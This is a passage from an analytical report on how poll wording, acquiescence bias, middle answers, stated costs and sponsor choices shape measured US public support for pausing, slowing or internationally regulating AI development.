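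There is also evidence against this explanation. Elsey and Moss found 70% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with 55% in the Monmouth poll, so their respondents were not less willing to restrain AI in every way. Both the sample and the disagreement among leaders remain plausible causes of the nine-point difference, but because the survey changed everything at once, its results do not show how much each contributed.

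### A survey with more opposition than support

Another Prolific survey, which an individual ran with 1,484 US respondents, found more people against a pause than for it. Respondents rated the statement "I support a pause on further AI research" on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Links to two short videos of experts talking about extinction and to two letters signed by experts appeared above the statement. This result suggests that endorsements don't reliably produce support.

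Half of the respondents finished the whole survey within 82 seconds, so most probably ignored the videos, which together ran for about two and a half minutes. The proposal was also much broader than YouGov's, since it covered all further research instead of "some kinds of AI development" and had no time limit. In a March 2023 poll by Public First, listed by AI Impacts, 24% thought banning new research into AI was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one, which suggests that this breadth affects support.

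Recruitment also differed. Elsey and Moss had advertised theirs only as a survey about current attitudes. People on Prolific could see this survey's subject in its title before deciding to take part, so those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to join. Its sample was matched to the US population on sex, age and ethnicity, but not on education or politics. The result is a poor estimate of national opinion, but it shows that majority support for "a pause" may not extend to every proposal called a pause.

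### Endorsements and conditions in newer polls

An endorsement and a condition can both raise support, but a condition changes the proposal, while an endorsement only adds information about who likes it. The effect of an endorsement should therefore depend on the endorser. Technology leaders who warn about their own industry may be especially convincing or especially suspect. In a July 2023 survey of voters by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, also on AI Impacts' list, 82% agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the industry themselves.

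Adding a condition to a pause changes the proposal. If more people support a pause "until stronger regulations are in place" than a six-month pause, they may prefer the conditional one, in which case the higher figure is not a distortion. But a condition can also work as an argument for the pause. It reassures people that the pause will end, and it implies that present regulations are too weak, a premise respondents may accept without noticing.

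Details about enforcement can alter a proposal in the same way. In that July survey, 49% supported "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. Support was about seven points lower than for a six-month pause in June. Respondents to the earlier questions could have imagined companies and researchers stopping voluntarily. Elsey and Moss suggested this might be why support for a pause in their data didn't vary by party, although support for regulation did.

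Verasight's item from the summer of 2025 included both an endorsement ("some experts") and a condition. In that poll, 67% were in favour and 16% were against, which is 80% support among those who took a side. That is higher than every 2023 result except YouGov's first poll. The endorsement and the condition may have raised support, but so may the two years that had passed or the fact that the item covered only systems that outperform humans at most tasks.

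What the condition requires may matter less than one would expect. The Future of Life Institute's survey found about as much support for a pause until safety is proven as Verasight's found for its pause, although proof of safety is a much harder condition to meet. Perhaps respondents saw a sensible condition and did not think hard about how long it might take to meet. The two surveys differ in too many ways to be sure.

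A 2026 question drew even more support without mentioning experts. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, while 8% disagreed. This is in effect a conditional pause, though the question doesn't use the word "pause". The agree-or-disagree format may have inflated the figure. In the same survey, support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, "until research proves them safe", was 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered.

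Endorsements would probably work differently now than in April 2023, when YouGov's preamble described the supporters as an unnamed group of technology leaders and the opponents as "critics". An accurate two-sided preamble in late 2026 could name the heads of leading AI companies as supporters and President Trump as an opponent. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of US adults disapprove of his handling of AI, so his opposition could make a slowdown more attractive to many people while putting off some of his supporters. Total support might then hardly change, even if the preamble moved Democrats and Republicans a long way in opposite directions.

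## How much support comes from a tendency to agree?

Some surveys on AI policy ask people whether they agree with a statement. Some respondents will agree with almost anything, and this tendency, called acquiescence, raises the reported support when the statement favours the policy.

Survey researchers have suggested that people may tend to agree because of their personality, out of deference to a researcher who seems to have higher status, or as a shortcut when they don't know what to answer. If it is a shortcut, agreeing should be most common on unfamiliar subjects, and rules for advanced AI are unfamiliar to many people.

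A tendency to agree can also create false differences between groups. By 1960, political scientists had found that a well-known questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes made less educated people look more authoritarian only because they agreed more readily with its statements.

To detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, researchers write two versions with opposite meanings, called opposite-keyed statements. If everyone answers based on content, the share who agree with one version should equal the share who disagree with the other. If some people acquiesce, agreement with both versions will be too high.

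### A test on 53 questions

Two political scientists applied this test in six surveys in the United States and China and published the results in 2023. Many of their 53 questions came from earlier research on rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. For each question, respondents saw a randomly chosen version. For example, some people judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the statement that he had not.

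On all but one of the 53 questions, measured belief was higher when people could express it by agreeing. One question was about whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election. In the original version, 64% endorsed the claim, but in the reversed version only 22% did. Paying people for correct answers did not eliminate this effect.

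The effect also appeared with statements of principle, which are closer to policy questions. Of the people who saw the original version, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose. The other group saw the reverse statement, that candidates need not accept the outcome, and only 52% disagreed with it.

The two researchers describe overestimates of 40 to 50 percentage points in the worst cases. This treats the reversed version as the truth, although acquiescence distorts that version as well, in the opposite direction. Their own correction splits the difference. Let p be the share who endorse a belief by agreeing with the original, and n the share who endorse it by disagreeing with the reversed version. If acquiescence raises p and lowers n by the same amount, then

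belief = (p + n) / 2

bias = (p − n) / 2

For the FBI question, this gives a belief of 43% and a bias of 21 points.

Their other correction is for comparisons between groups, such as graduates and non-graduates. It either estimates a separate bias for each group or gives the two versions equal weight so the bias cancels out. Both corrections assume that the tendency to agree is equally strong in the two versions. The researchers had not tested this, so they recommend also publishing the results for each version separately.

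### Who agrees with everything?

In the 2023 results, acquiescence was most common among people who were very conservative or very liberal, younger, or worse with numbers. It also appeared to be more common among less educated people, but that result was a mistake. Other researchers found that the analysis had treated −3105, the code for "none of the above", as an amount of education for 14 of the 2,055 people in one survey. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and respondents who reported a postgraduate degree showed the most acquiescence.

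Decades of research had suggested the opposite, so in August 2025 the second team repeated the experiment on two platforms. It surveyed 2,193 people through Lucid, the online platform that had supplied the original sample, and 3,036 through a panel with better quality control. The average gap between the two versions of a question was 15 points in the original data, 12 in the repeat on Lucid, and 5 on the better panel, where education made no difference.

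The likely explanation is that some people on Lucid claimed degrees they did not have and clicked through the questions without reading them. Attention checks removed only some of these respondents, since the pattern was weaker but still present among people who passed every check. A survey of AI opinion that uses a poor panel may therefore overstate agreement, and a surprising result for a small group, such as people with doctorates, may come mostly from people who don't belong to it.

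### Support and opposition in the same survey

The 2023 AIMS supplement included two opposite statements on slowing AI (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). One was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and the other replaced "support" with "oppose". Among people with an opinion, 71% agreed with the first and 37% agreed with the second.

These shares add up to 108%, so some people seem to have agreed with both. A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a share a of respondents agree with anything, and that everyone else answers truthfully. If s is the share of these truthful respondents who support the regulation, then

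0.71 = a + (1 − a)s

0.37 = a + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Adding the two equations gives 1.08 = 1 + a, so a is 0.08. True support is then (0.71 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 68%. The tendency to agree would have raised the reported figure by only two or three points.

The model doesn't show what the 8% who agree with anything really think of the regulation. Support in the whole group is 71% if all of them support it, 63% if none do, and 67% if they are evenly divided. The averaging formula also gives 67%.

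This correction is small because the policy is popular. Among the 71% who agreed, people who mean it far outnumber those who agree with everything. The correction would be larger for a less popular view. If 15% of a sample agreed with a conspiracy theory and 8% agreed with anything, only about 8% of the truthful respondents would believe the theory, and around half of the reported belief would be false.

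Anthis and colleagues write that substantial majorities supported campaigns and regulations to slow AI "even when accounting for acquiescence bias". The reversed statement supports this for regulation. The statements on public campaigns and on banning smarter-than-human AI had no reversed version, but we can calculate how much acquiescence would remove the majority. If a share p agree with a statement, true support falls to half when acquiescence, a, reaches 2p − 1. For the 63% who supported the ban, that is 26%, about three times the estimate from the regulation statements.

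The AI Policy Institute found in 2026 that 82% of voters agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If 8% of those voters would have agreed with anything, support among the rest would be 80%. The 8% comes from a survey on a different subject, but even doubling it would lower support among the rest only to 79%.

### Other ways to reach 108%

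In the model, nobody disagrees with both statements. In fact, the total exceeds 100% by the share who agreed with both minus the share who disagreed with both. If 15% agreed with both and 7% disagreed with both, the total would still be 108%, but 72% of the people who gave consistent answers would support the regulation. Anyone could count these shares in the raw answers, which Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues published with their dataset, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*.

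A person who likes some regulations that slow AI and dislikes others could also honestly agree with both, since the mildest positive answer was "somewhat agree".

Some respondents may also have misread the opposing statement, which differs from the supporting one by one word. Suppose true support is 71% and nobody agrees automatically. If 19% of respondents read "oppose" as "support", agreement with the opposing statement would be 0.81 × 0.29 + 0.19 × 0.71, or 37%. The data would look the same as if some respondents tended to agree, but the 71% would need no correction.

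People who chose "no opinion" on a statement complicate the calculation further, because the percentage for that statement excludes them. Suppose 71 of 100 people support the regulation and 29 oppose it. If 22 of the supporters find the opposing statement confusing and choose "no opinion", 29 of the remaining 78 people agree with the opposing statement, which is again 37%.

Under all of these alternatives, support stays at around 70% of people with an opinion, slightly above the model's result. But the survey may understate acquiescence, because the same people saw both statements and anyone who noticed the contradiction could make their answers consistent. The 2023 experiments avoided this problem by showing each person only one version.

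Support is lower as a share of all adults, including those with no opinion. The 71% is 22 points higher than the 49% who said AI was developing too fast. Half of that gap comes from counting people with no opinion, since leaving out the 19% who were not sure about the pace raises the 49% to 60%. Correcting for the tendency to agree closes only about three of the remaining 11 points.

### The pause question from the critics' side

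AIMS also repeated YouGov's question about a six-month pause in two forms, one of which Anthis and colleagues call reversed. The original form, which included the case for the open letter, produced 69.1% support, and the reversed form produced 65.9%. If people answering the reversed form had been supporting the critics of the pause, the two figures would add up to 135%, and by the model above, 35% of the sample would have agreed with anything.

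Comparing the original and reversed forms cannot detect a tendency to agree, because "support" meant backing the pause in both. Respondents to the reversed form read that critics of the letter saw "enormous social and economic benefits" in AI research. They were then asked, as in the original, whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause. The 65.9% who supported the pause had therefore read an argument against it.

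AIMS does provide some evidence about preambles. YouGov's own experiment compared questions with no argument, with the supporters' case and with both sides, but not with the critics' case alone. In AIMS, replacing the supporters' case with the critics' lowered support by only three points. The support percentages for both versions include people who were not sure, so they don't have the problem with the regulation figures.

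The small difference may still understate the effect of the argument. The same respondents answered both forms, so by the time they reached the second they had read both cases and might have wanted to repeat their earlier answer. An experiment that showed each person only one form would test this better.

### Encouraging and discouraging the same technology

A later survey put opposite policies into separate statements and offered a neutral answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI that can experience the world from its own point of view. Each person rated seven statements drawn at random from 14, so about 385 members of the public rated each one. The rest of the answers in the table were "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know".

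| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | AI researchers: agree | AI researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should encourage its development and deployment | 24% | 48% | 29% | 39% |
| Governments should discourage its development and deployment | 41% | 27% | 24% | 55% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 27% | 46% | 41% | 33% |
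| Developers should actively try to avoid building it | 44% | 26% | 27% | 52% |

Acquiescence should make agreement more common than disagreement when the answers to two opposite statements are added together. The public's answers do not show this. Agreement and disagreement balance almost exactly on the two statements about developers, and disagreement exceeds agreement by ten points in total on the two about governments. These respondents, from Prolific, may have read more carefully than the people in the worse samples described above. But each statement received so few answers that a few points of acquiescence could easily go unnoticed.

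Encouraging and discouraging are also not exact opposites, since a government can do neither, and anyone who prefers that should disagree with both statements. If 5% of the public did so, that alone would produce the ten-point surplus of disagreement, and a larger number could conceal some acquiescence. The researchers' answers show this position more clearly, because more of them disagreed than agreed with each statement about governments. Only 29% wanted governments to encourage such systems, but 55% were against governments discouraging them. A pollster who had asked only about discouragement could have reported the 55% alone, which would sound like enthusiasm for the systems.

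The survey also shows that acquiescence can explain little of a large gap between two results. 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed, which is 43% support among those who took a side. In AIMS, 69% of people with an opinion had agreed with a global ban on sentience in AI. For acquiescence to account for the difference, nearly half of the AIMS respondents would have had to agree with any statement. Other differences between the surveys must matter more. For example, AIMS had no neutral answer, and it defined sentience by happiness and suffering, whereas Dreksler and colleagues also counted seeing and hearing as subjective experience.

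### Asking without "agree"

Pollsters can avoid most of the problem by asking how fast AI development should go, with answers from "much slower" to "much faster", instead of asking people to agree that it should slow down. None of the answers then amounts to agreeing with the pollster. The 2026 questions on whether AI is moving too fast were mostly of this kind, and at least 60% chose "too fast" in all five polls. The support for restraint in agree-or-disagree surveys is therefore unlikely to come mainly from their format.

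Another method is to show both statements together. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, does this for political rumours. Respondents choose which of two opposite claims is more likely to be true and then say how confident they are. An AI version could ask people to choose between "the government should slow down AI development" and "the government should not slow down AI development". Questions that ask whether people "support or oppose" a policy also name both answers, so the tendency to agree should affect them less than it affects a single statement.

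These formats are not necessarily better. The two political scientists who ran the 2023 experiments tried a multiple-choice version of their questions and found no evidence that it was better. The format also required them to decide what the other options should be. A pollster who offers an alternative to slowing AI faces the same choice, and "let companies set the pace" would probably attract different people from "stay ahead of China".

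## How does the alternative offered change the answer?

The share of people who say they want AI to slow down can depend heavily on the other answers offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, apparently from May 2024, 50% of the 1,053 respondents agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 33% disagreed. A few questions later, the same people were asked whether progress should be going faster or slower and could only choose one of those two answers, and 83% said slower.

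Only 17% chose "faster", so at least 16% of the sample had disagreed with the statement and then picked "slower". They may not have changed their minds, since someone content with today's pace can reject a significant slowdown and still prefer slower to faster if forced to choose. The 17% who had been unsure about the statement also had to choose between the two.

### Three wordings from 2023

In its first poll, which YouGov ran with 1,001 voters in July 2023, the AI Policy Institute had already asked three differently worded questions about slowing AI development. AI Impacts lists the wordings and results. The table also includes two polls that offered a middle answer. One is by the research firm Public First and comes from AI Impacts' list, and the other is from Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024).

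| Poll | Choice offered | For slowing | Against | Neither or not sure | For slowing, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | agree or disagree that stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good | 62% | 26% | 12% | 70% |
| Same poll | slow down, or develop and deploy AI more quickly | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| Same poll | go "slowly and deliberately", or speed up | 82% | 8% | 10% | 91% |
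| AI Policy Institute, May 2024 | agree or disagree that stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good | 50% | 33% | 17% | 60% |
| Same poll | slower or faster | 83% | 17% | not offered | 83% |
| Public First, March 2023 | slow down, keep the same pace, or accelerate | 33% | 11% | 56% | 75% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | a seven-point scale from speeding up to slowing down | 47% | 24% | 29% | 66% |

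The 62%, 72% and 82% all come from the same voters, so differences between samples cannot explain the gaps. The first wording went furthest, since it included stopping AI altogether. It got the least support, even though it was the only one in agree-or-disagree form, which should have raised support because people tend to agree with statements put to them.

The second wording left out the halt and offered a choice between slowing AI development and developing AI "more quickly". Voters who wanted development to continue at the same pace could only choose "not sure". The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, gives 8% instead of 12% for "more quickly", which makes little difference to the comparison.

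The third wording added "deliberately", which describes a way of working that most people approve of, but gave "speed up" no matching word such as "efficiently". It also offered going slowly rather than slowing down, so a person who thinks AI already develops at a careful pace could choose "slowly and deliberately" to keep it that way. Voters had also read brief arguments before this question. The 20-point difference between the first and third wordings therefore has several possible causes, and the poll can't separate them.

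### What a middle answer does

Public First offered the present pace as an answer, and 39% chose it, while 33% wanted to slow down. Together the two groups make 72%, the same share that chose "slow down" in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which left out the present pace. The exact match is surely a coincidence, since the polls had different samples and were four months apart. But most people who are happy with the present pace would plausibly choose "slow down" when that answer is missing, if they see going too fast as the worse mistake.

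In American split-ballot experiments on other subjects, published around 1980, Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman found that listing a middle answer typically moved 10 to 20% of respondents into it, mostly people without strong feelings. The balance between the two sides changed little. On that evidence, offering a middle answer should reduce the percentage who favor slowing AI development but leave the ratio of slowing to speeding up roughly the same.

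The AI polls don't fit this pattern neatly. In Verasight's poll, about twice as many people favoured slowing down as speeding up. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, which offered a choice between slower and faster, it was about five times as many. The missing middle answer can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 29% at Verasight's midpoint had moved to the slowing side, the total would have been 76%, below the 83% in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

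The rest may come from what Verasight said about the alternative. Its question gave a reason for speeding up, that AI will make "our lives better and our economies richer", and reasons for slowing down, safety risks and harm to workers. The AI Policy Institute's question gave no reasons. Respondents who had just read about better lives may have found speeding up more attractive, though the difference could also come from the samples. (Verasight's summary mentions 3,000 adults, but 1,000 answered this question. The published margin of 3.5 points fits the smaller number, since 3,000 respondents would give about 1.8 before weighting.)

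Verasight's 47% also includes both strong and weak preferences. Of all respondents, 24% chose the far end of the scale, 9% chose the next point in and 14% chose the point just past the middle. The midpoint had no label, so the 29% who chose it may have wanted the present pace, seen merit in both sides or not known what to think.

The wording of the middle answer also matters. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% were "equally concerned and excited". About two weeks earlier, AIPI had asked likely voters a similar question with "totally neutral" as the middle answer. Only 19% chose it, while 56% were concerned and 18% excited. Pew's label describes somebody with strong hopes and strong fears much better than AIPI's does. The polls also covered different populations, so the label probably explains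 only part of the difference.

A middle answer doesn't always attract many people. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. 68% chose "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The majorities in 2026 who said AI was moving too fast could also have chosen an answer that expressed satisfaction with the pace. Support for restraint can therefore be large even when a question offers a middle answer, although no comparable 2026 poll asked people to choose between policies of slower, unchanged and faster development.

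Forced-choice questions still have some merit. They reveal slight leanings that a middle answer would hide, and lawmakers also have to choose yes or no when they vote on a bill. But journalists mislead readers when they report the result as though respondents had proposed the winning answer themselves.

### The same ban with 63% support or 21%

AIPI's June 2026 survey contains the clearest case. It described three approaches to AI regulation and asked people to choose between two at a time:

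- No regulation would leave AI companies without new requirements and make users responsible for anything illegal.
- Guardrails would oblige companies to build in safety and security measures, including ones that prevent AI from "evading human control".
- A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe. This is what earlier sections have called a conditional pause.

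| Choice between | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban and no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails and ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Both questions described the ban almost identically. At least 29% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation but preferred guardrails to the ban (63 + 66 − 100). These voters would count as supporters of a ban if a pollster published only the first comparison, and as opponents if the pollster published only the second. When the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation, support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans.

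The AI Policy Institute interpreted the 63% as mostly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative". That seems right, but the 21% depends just as much on the alternative offered. The guardrails option includes a promise that AI will not escape human control, and a voter who believes this is achievable has little reason to prefer a ban. According to the institute's report, supporters of regulation consider human control of powerful AI an unsolved problem. An option with guardrails that "reduce the risk but cannot remove it" would be more realistic, and the ban would probably get more support against it.

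The survey made the same comparison for data centres. When the alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents preferred to allow no new ones in their community, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. This 19-point drop is less than half as large as the drop for the ban on more powerful systems. One possible reason is that AI safety rules don't address objections to data centres about noise, water or electricity bills.

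### Alternatives that come with extras

In other forced-choice questions, each answer combines a speed with something else. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% preferred slow development in which companies "get it right the first time", even if breakthroughs come later. The other 23% preferred quick development and earlier breakthroughs, even with some mistakes. The shares add up to 100%, so the result includes no middle or "not sure" answers.

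This question at least gives each option a drawback, delay for one and mistakes for the other, but it promises success only for the slow option. A company can take its time and still get things wrong, and some people who favor speed may believe that engineers learn from mistakes in early versions. A fairer choice would have been between "slowly, with fewer mistakes but later breakthroughs" and "quickly, with more mistakes but earlier breakthroughs". The question was also about how companies should behave, so the 77% includes people who might oppose a law that slowed companies down.

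Answers varied with generation as well as wording. The share favoring slow development was 91% among baby boomers, 77% in Generation X, 63% among millennials and 74% in Generation Z.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, used longer statements. In its broadest question, Statement A began with the idea that AI should "serve people, not replace them", then called for human control, protection for children, privacy, limits on concentrated power and liability for harm. Statement B called for fast progress, low barriers and narrow liability, with markets deciding what works. Of those surveyed, 80% chose A, 10% chose B and 10% were not sure.

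Someone who wanted fast progress and strong privacy rights had no statement to agree with. Statement A also does not mention speed, so it would be wrong to report the 80% as support for slowing AI. The same survey split most of these themes into five narrower pairs, and between 69% and 77% chose the cautious statement in each, less than the share who chose the broader statement A. Perhaps nearly everyone found something to like in A, or something to dislike in B.

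When the ambitious option is worded more appealingly, the split can be much closer. In a survey published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation (2024), 39% of British adults prioritized "staying at the frontier" and 43% prioritized responsible development. This survey is two years older and from a different country, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, "staying at the frontier" is a goal people can be proud of, unlike "speed up", which gives only a direction.

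### Choosing one approach or rating several

The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 also shows that answers differ when people choose one option rather than rate several. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, published the full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). When asked how "superhuman AI" should be developed, 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Another 16%, whom the firm calls "bought in", wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and a further 16% gave an answer that the firm classed as ambiguous.

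The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasised that only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", an answer it described as support for the status quo. The institute's press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* then quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence".

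The 95% is everyone who did not choose the most extreme answer. About 31% of adults neither chose it nor asked for a ban or a wait. Some 11% of adults were happy with normal business processes, arguably a better description of the status quo than "as quickly as possible", and the rest of that 31% gave ambiguous answers or were unsure. The 64% who wanted a ban or proof of safety first are a majority even without this group.

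Elsewhere in the questionnaire, people rated several approaches one by one, so they could support as many as they liked. In these ratings, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Regulating advanced AI "like software" was among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause, though software faces much lighter rules than medicines do. Even unrestricted development had 39% support among people who scored low on a test of AI knowledge. These people were 15% of the sample, so supporters in this group alone were about 6% of all respondents, more than the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" when they had to pick one answer.

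As with slowing and stopping, people can accept several policies and still prefer one. A politician who promised every popular approach could not keep all of those promises.

### What slowing would cost

In many of its 2026 questions, AIPI told voters that a policy could slow innovation, and majorities supported the policies anyway. Voters favoured a bill requiring safety tests before release by 71% to 13%, a formal safety review by 65% to 19%, and government testing for national security risks by 59% to 23%. Each question also included critics' objections to government control and supporters' arguments for the policy. AIPI didn't ask anyone a version without the warning about innovation, so the survey can't show how much the warning reduced support.

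The phrase "slow innovation" is also vague. It doesn't mention specific losses, such as a medicine arriving five years later or voters' incomes growing more slowly, and many voters may not see slower innovation as a loss at all.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from early 2026 suggests which drawbacks of slowing AI would matter most to people. In it, 57% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. For the economy, only 19% expected a positive impact and 38% a negative one. A warning about lost growth might therefore persuade few people to oppose a slowdown, because most don't expect AI to help the economy. A warning about delayed medicines should persuade more.

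Bryson Gillette's survey came close to that test. Respondents read about possible benefits of "expert-level AI", meaning systems as good as skilled specialists at a wide range of tasks, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it. But 57% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it, so at least 40% of the sample gave both answers. The questionnaire did not say that waiting would delay the cures, however, and respondents could have thought existing AI would provide them.

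Researchers at the University of Maryland survey people more thoroughly, by having them read a briefing and arguments before they answer. In a questionnaire by the university's Program for Public Consultation (2024), people read that AI might create life-saving drugs, detect tumours earlier and add several trillion dollars to the world economy. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a later University of Maryland survey in which people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI. This is good evidence that people can take that risk seriously and still want regulation. It is weaker evidence of support for slowing or pausing AI, because the harm to innovation would be larger and more certain.

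A pollster could measure the effect of mentioning a specific cost by asking everyone about the same one-year pause but telling only one random group that it would probably delay some new medicines by a year. Another group could read that the pause would prevent a serious accident, since a question that states only the cost is as one-sided as one that states only the danger.

### How sponsors choose the alternative

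Advocates of caution tend to contrast it with haste or a complete absence of rules, while opponents of regulation tend to contrast it with lost jobs and bureaucracy. Neither side has to invent these alternatives. In its 2023 press release, the AI Policy Institute said that its core mission was to demonstrate that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI", so it had little reason to look for the most attractive version of faster development to offer as the alternative.

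In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's bill SB 1047 both sponsored polls on it. The bill would have required developers of advanced AI to run safety tests and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It was not a proposal to slow AI, but the polls show how much question wording can differ between sponsors.

In the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The question described the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, then the opponents' argument that the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of the state and hurt small developers. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, 28% of voters were in favor and 46% against. Just before answering, they read that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars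 for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats".

Both questions warned that companies might leave California, so that argument alone can't explain the gap. The Chamber's question also described the bill differently, as a threat to small firms instead of a duty to test dangerous models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, is quoted in The American Prospect calling it a "push poll question", one designed to move opinion instead of measuring it, and saying that it described "a made-up bill". The Chamber's poll also had a neutral answer, which 26% chose. Among the rest, 38% supported the bill, compared with 75% of those who took a side in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

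At the other extreme, Economic Security Project Action, which had co-sponsored the bill, reported in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted the governor to sign it.

The most useful of these polls is the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The institute's director worked out the wording with Dean Ball, a research fellow who was sceptical of regulating AI. More than six in ten voters supported the bill. The institute's own polls that summer had found 59%, 65% and 70% support, so its usual wording does not seem to have inflated support by much. A joint questionnaire may still not be neutral, because two experts can share a blind spot, but it does prevent either side from setting its own position against a weak alternative.

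Readers can make some of these checks themselves when a sponsor publishes the whole questionnaire. The AI Policy Institute wrote in its 2026 report that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". But the question that produced the 78%, a choice between guardrails and no regulation, as published describes the two approaches without giving an argument against guardrails. Summaries can also differ from the underlying numbers. In Bryson Gillette's summary, the "bought in" group for expert-level AI is just under one in ten, but in its tables the group is 17%.

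Even a complete questionnaire leaves out the alternatives that a sponsor tried in earlier drafts and dropped. If an organisation tests its favourite policy against five alternatives and publishes only the poll with the weakest one, readers see a comparison that looks fair and have no way to know about the other four.

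## What do people endorse when they support international regulation of AI?

"International regulation" of AI could mean a treaty that obliges governments to pass certain laws, a United Nations agency with inspectors, technical standards that companies are free to ignore, a worldwide ban on some kinds of AI, or just regular talks between governments. If pollsters use only the general term, respondents pick one of these meanings, and their answers don't show which. The question may also leave open whether the rules would be binding, whether they would cover all AI or only the most advanced systems, and whether they would replace national laws or add to them.

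Even a detailed question leaves much open to interpretation. In June 2026, AIPI asked likely voters about shared safety standards and compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. Those agreements work very differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, while a government that doesn't want to follow an international aviation standard can usually notify the UN's aviation body that its own rules differ.

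The same question is also unclear about who would take part. The proposal is to work with "other countries", but the argument in favour is for "coordinating with allies", and the AI Policy Institute labelled the result "Coordinate with allies on standards" in its report. An agreement among allies would leave out China. Some voters would see that exclusion as the purpose of the agreement, while others would see it as the main flaw.

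### From cooperation to enforcement

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey on the subject. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, using online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 (KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, 2025). The other recent questions come from US polls, including a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The table orders the questions roughly by how much a supporter commits to.

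| Survey | What respondents judged | What a supporter accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | whether they would trust an AI system more if it "adheres to international AI standards" | standards that companies could follow voluntarily | 83% agree |
| Balara, May 2026 | whether the US should coordinate with other countries or act independently | some form of cooperation | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |
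| AIPI, June 2026 | the US "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI" | common standards, binding or not | 55% support, 26% oppose, 19% not sure |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | whether AI "should be regulated by" international law and regulation | law, with no lawmaker or enforcer named | 76% agree, 9% disagree, 15% neutral |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | how superhuman AI should be developed | no development until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% |
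| University of Maryland, July–August 2025 | the US working to create a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | a ban and an international agency to enforce it | 74% in favour |

Support for international regulation does not fall as the proposed commitment grows. Coordination alone got 51% support, while a treaty with its own enforcement agency got 74%. The format of the question and the kind of AI it covers seem to affect support more than how binding the proposal is.

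The Fox poll offered acting independently as the alternative to coordination, and independence is attractive in itself. In AIPI's poll, voters could only support or oppose working with others. Among those who took a side, 68% supported it, against 51% for coordination in the Fox poll. The difference between the polls was small among Democrats (66% and about 60%) but large among Republicans (60% and about 40%). Many Republicans therefore seem willing to accept shared standards when independence isn't offered as the alternative. But the polls also differed in their samples and in the arguments they presented, so this reading is no more than plausible.

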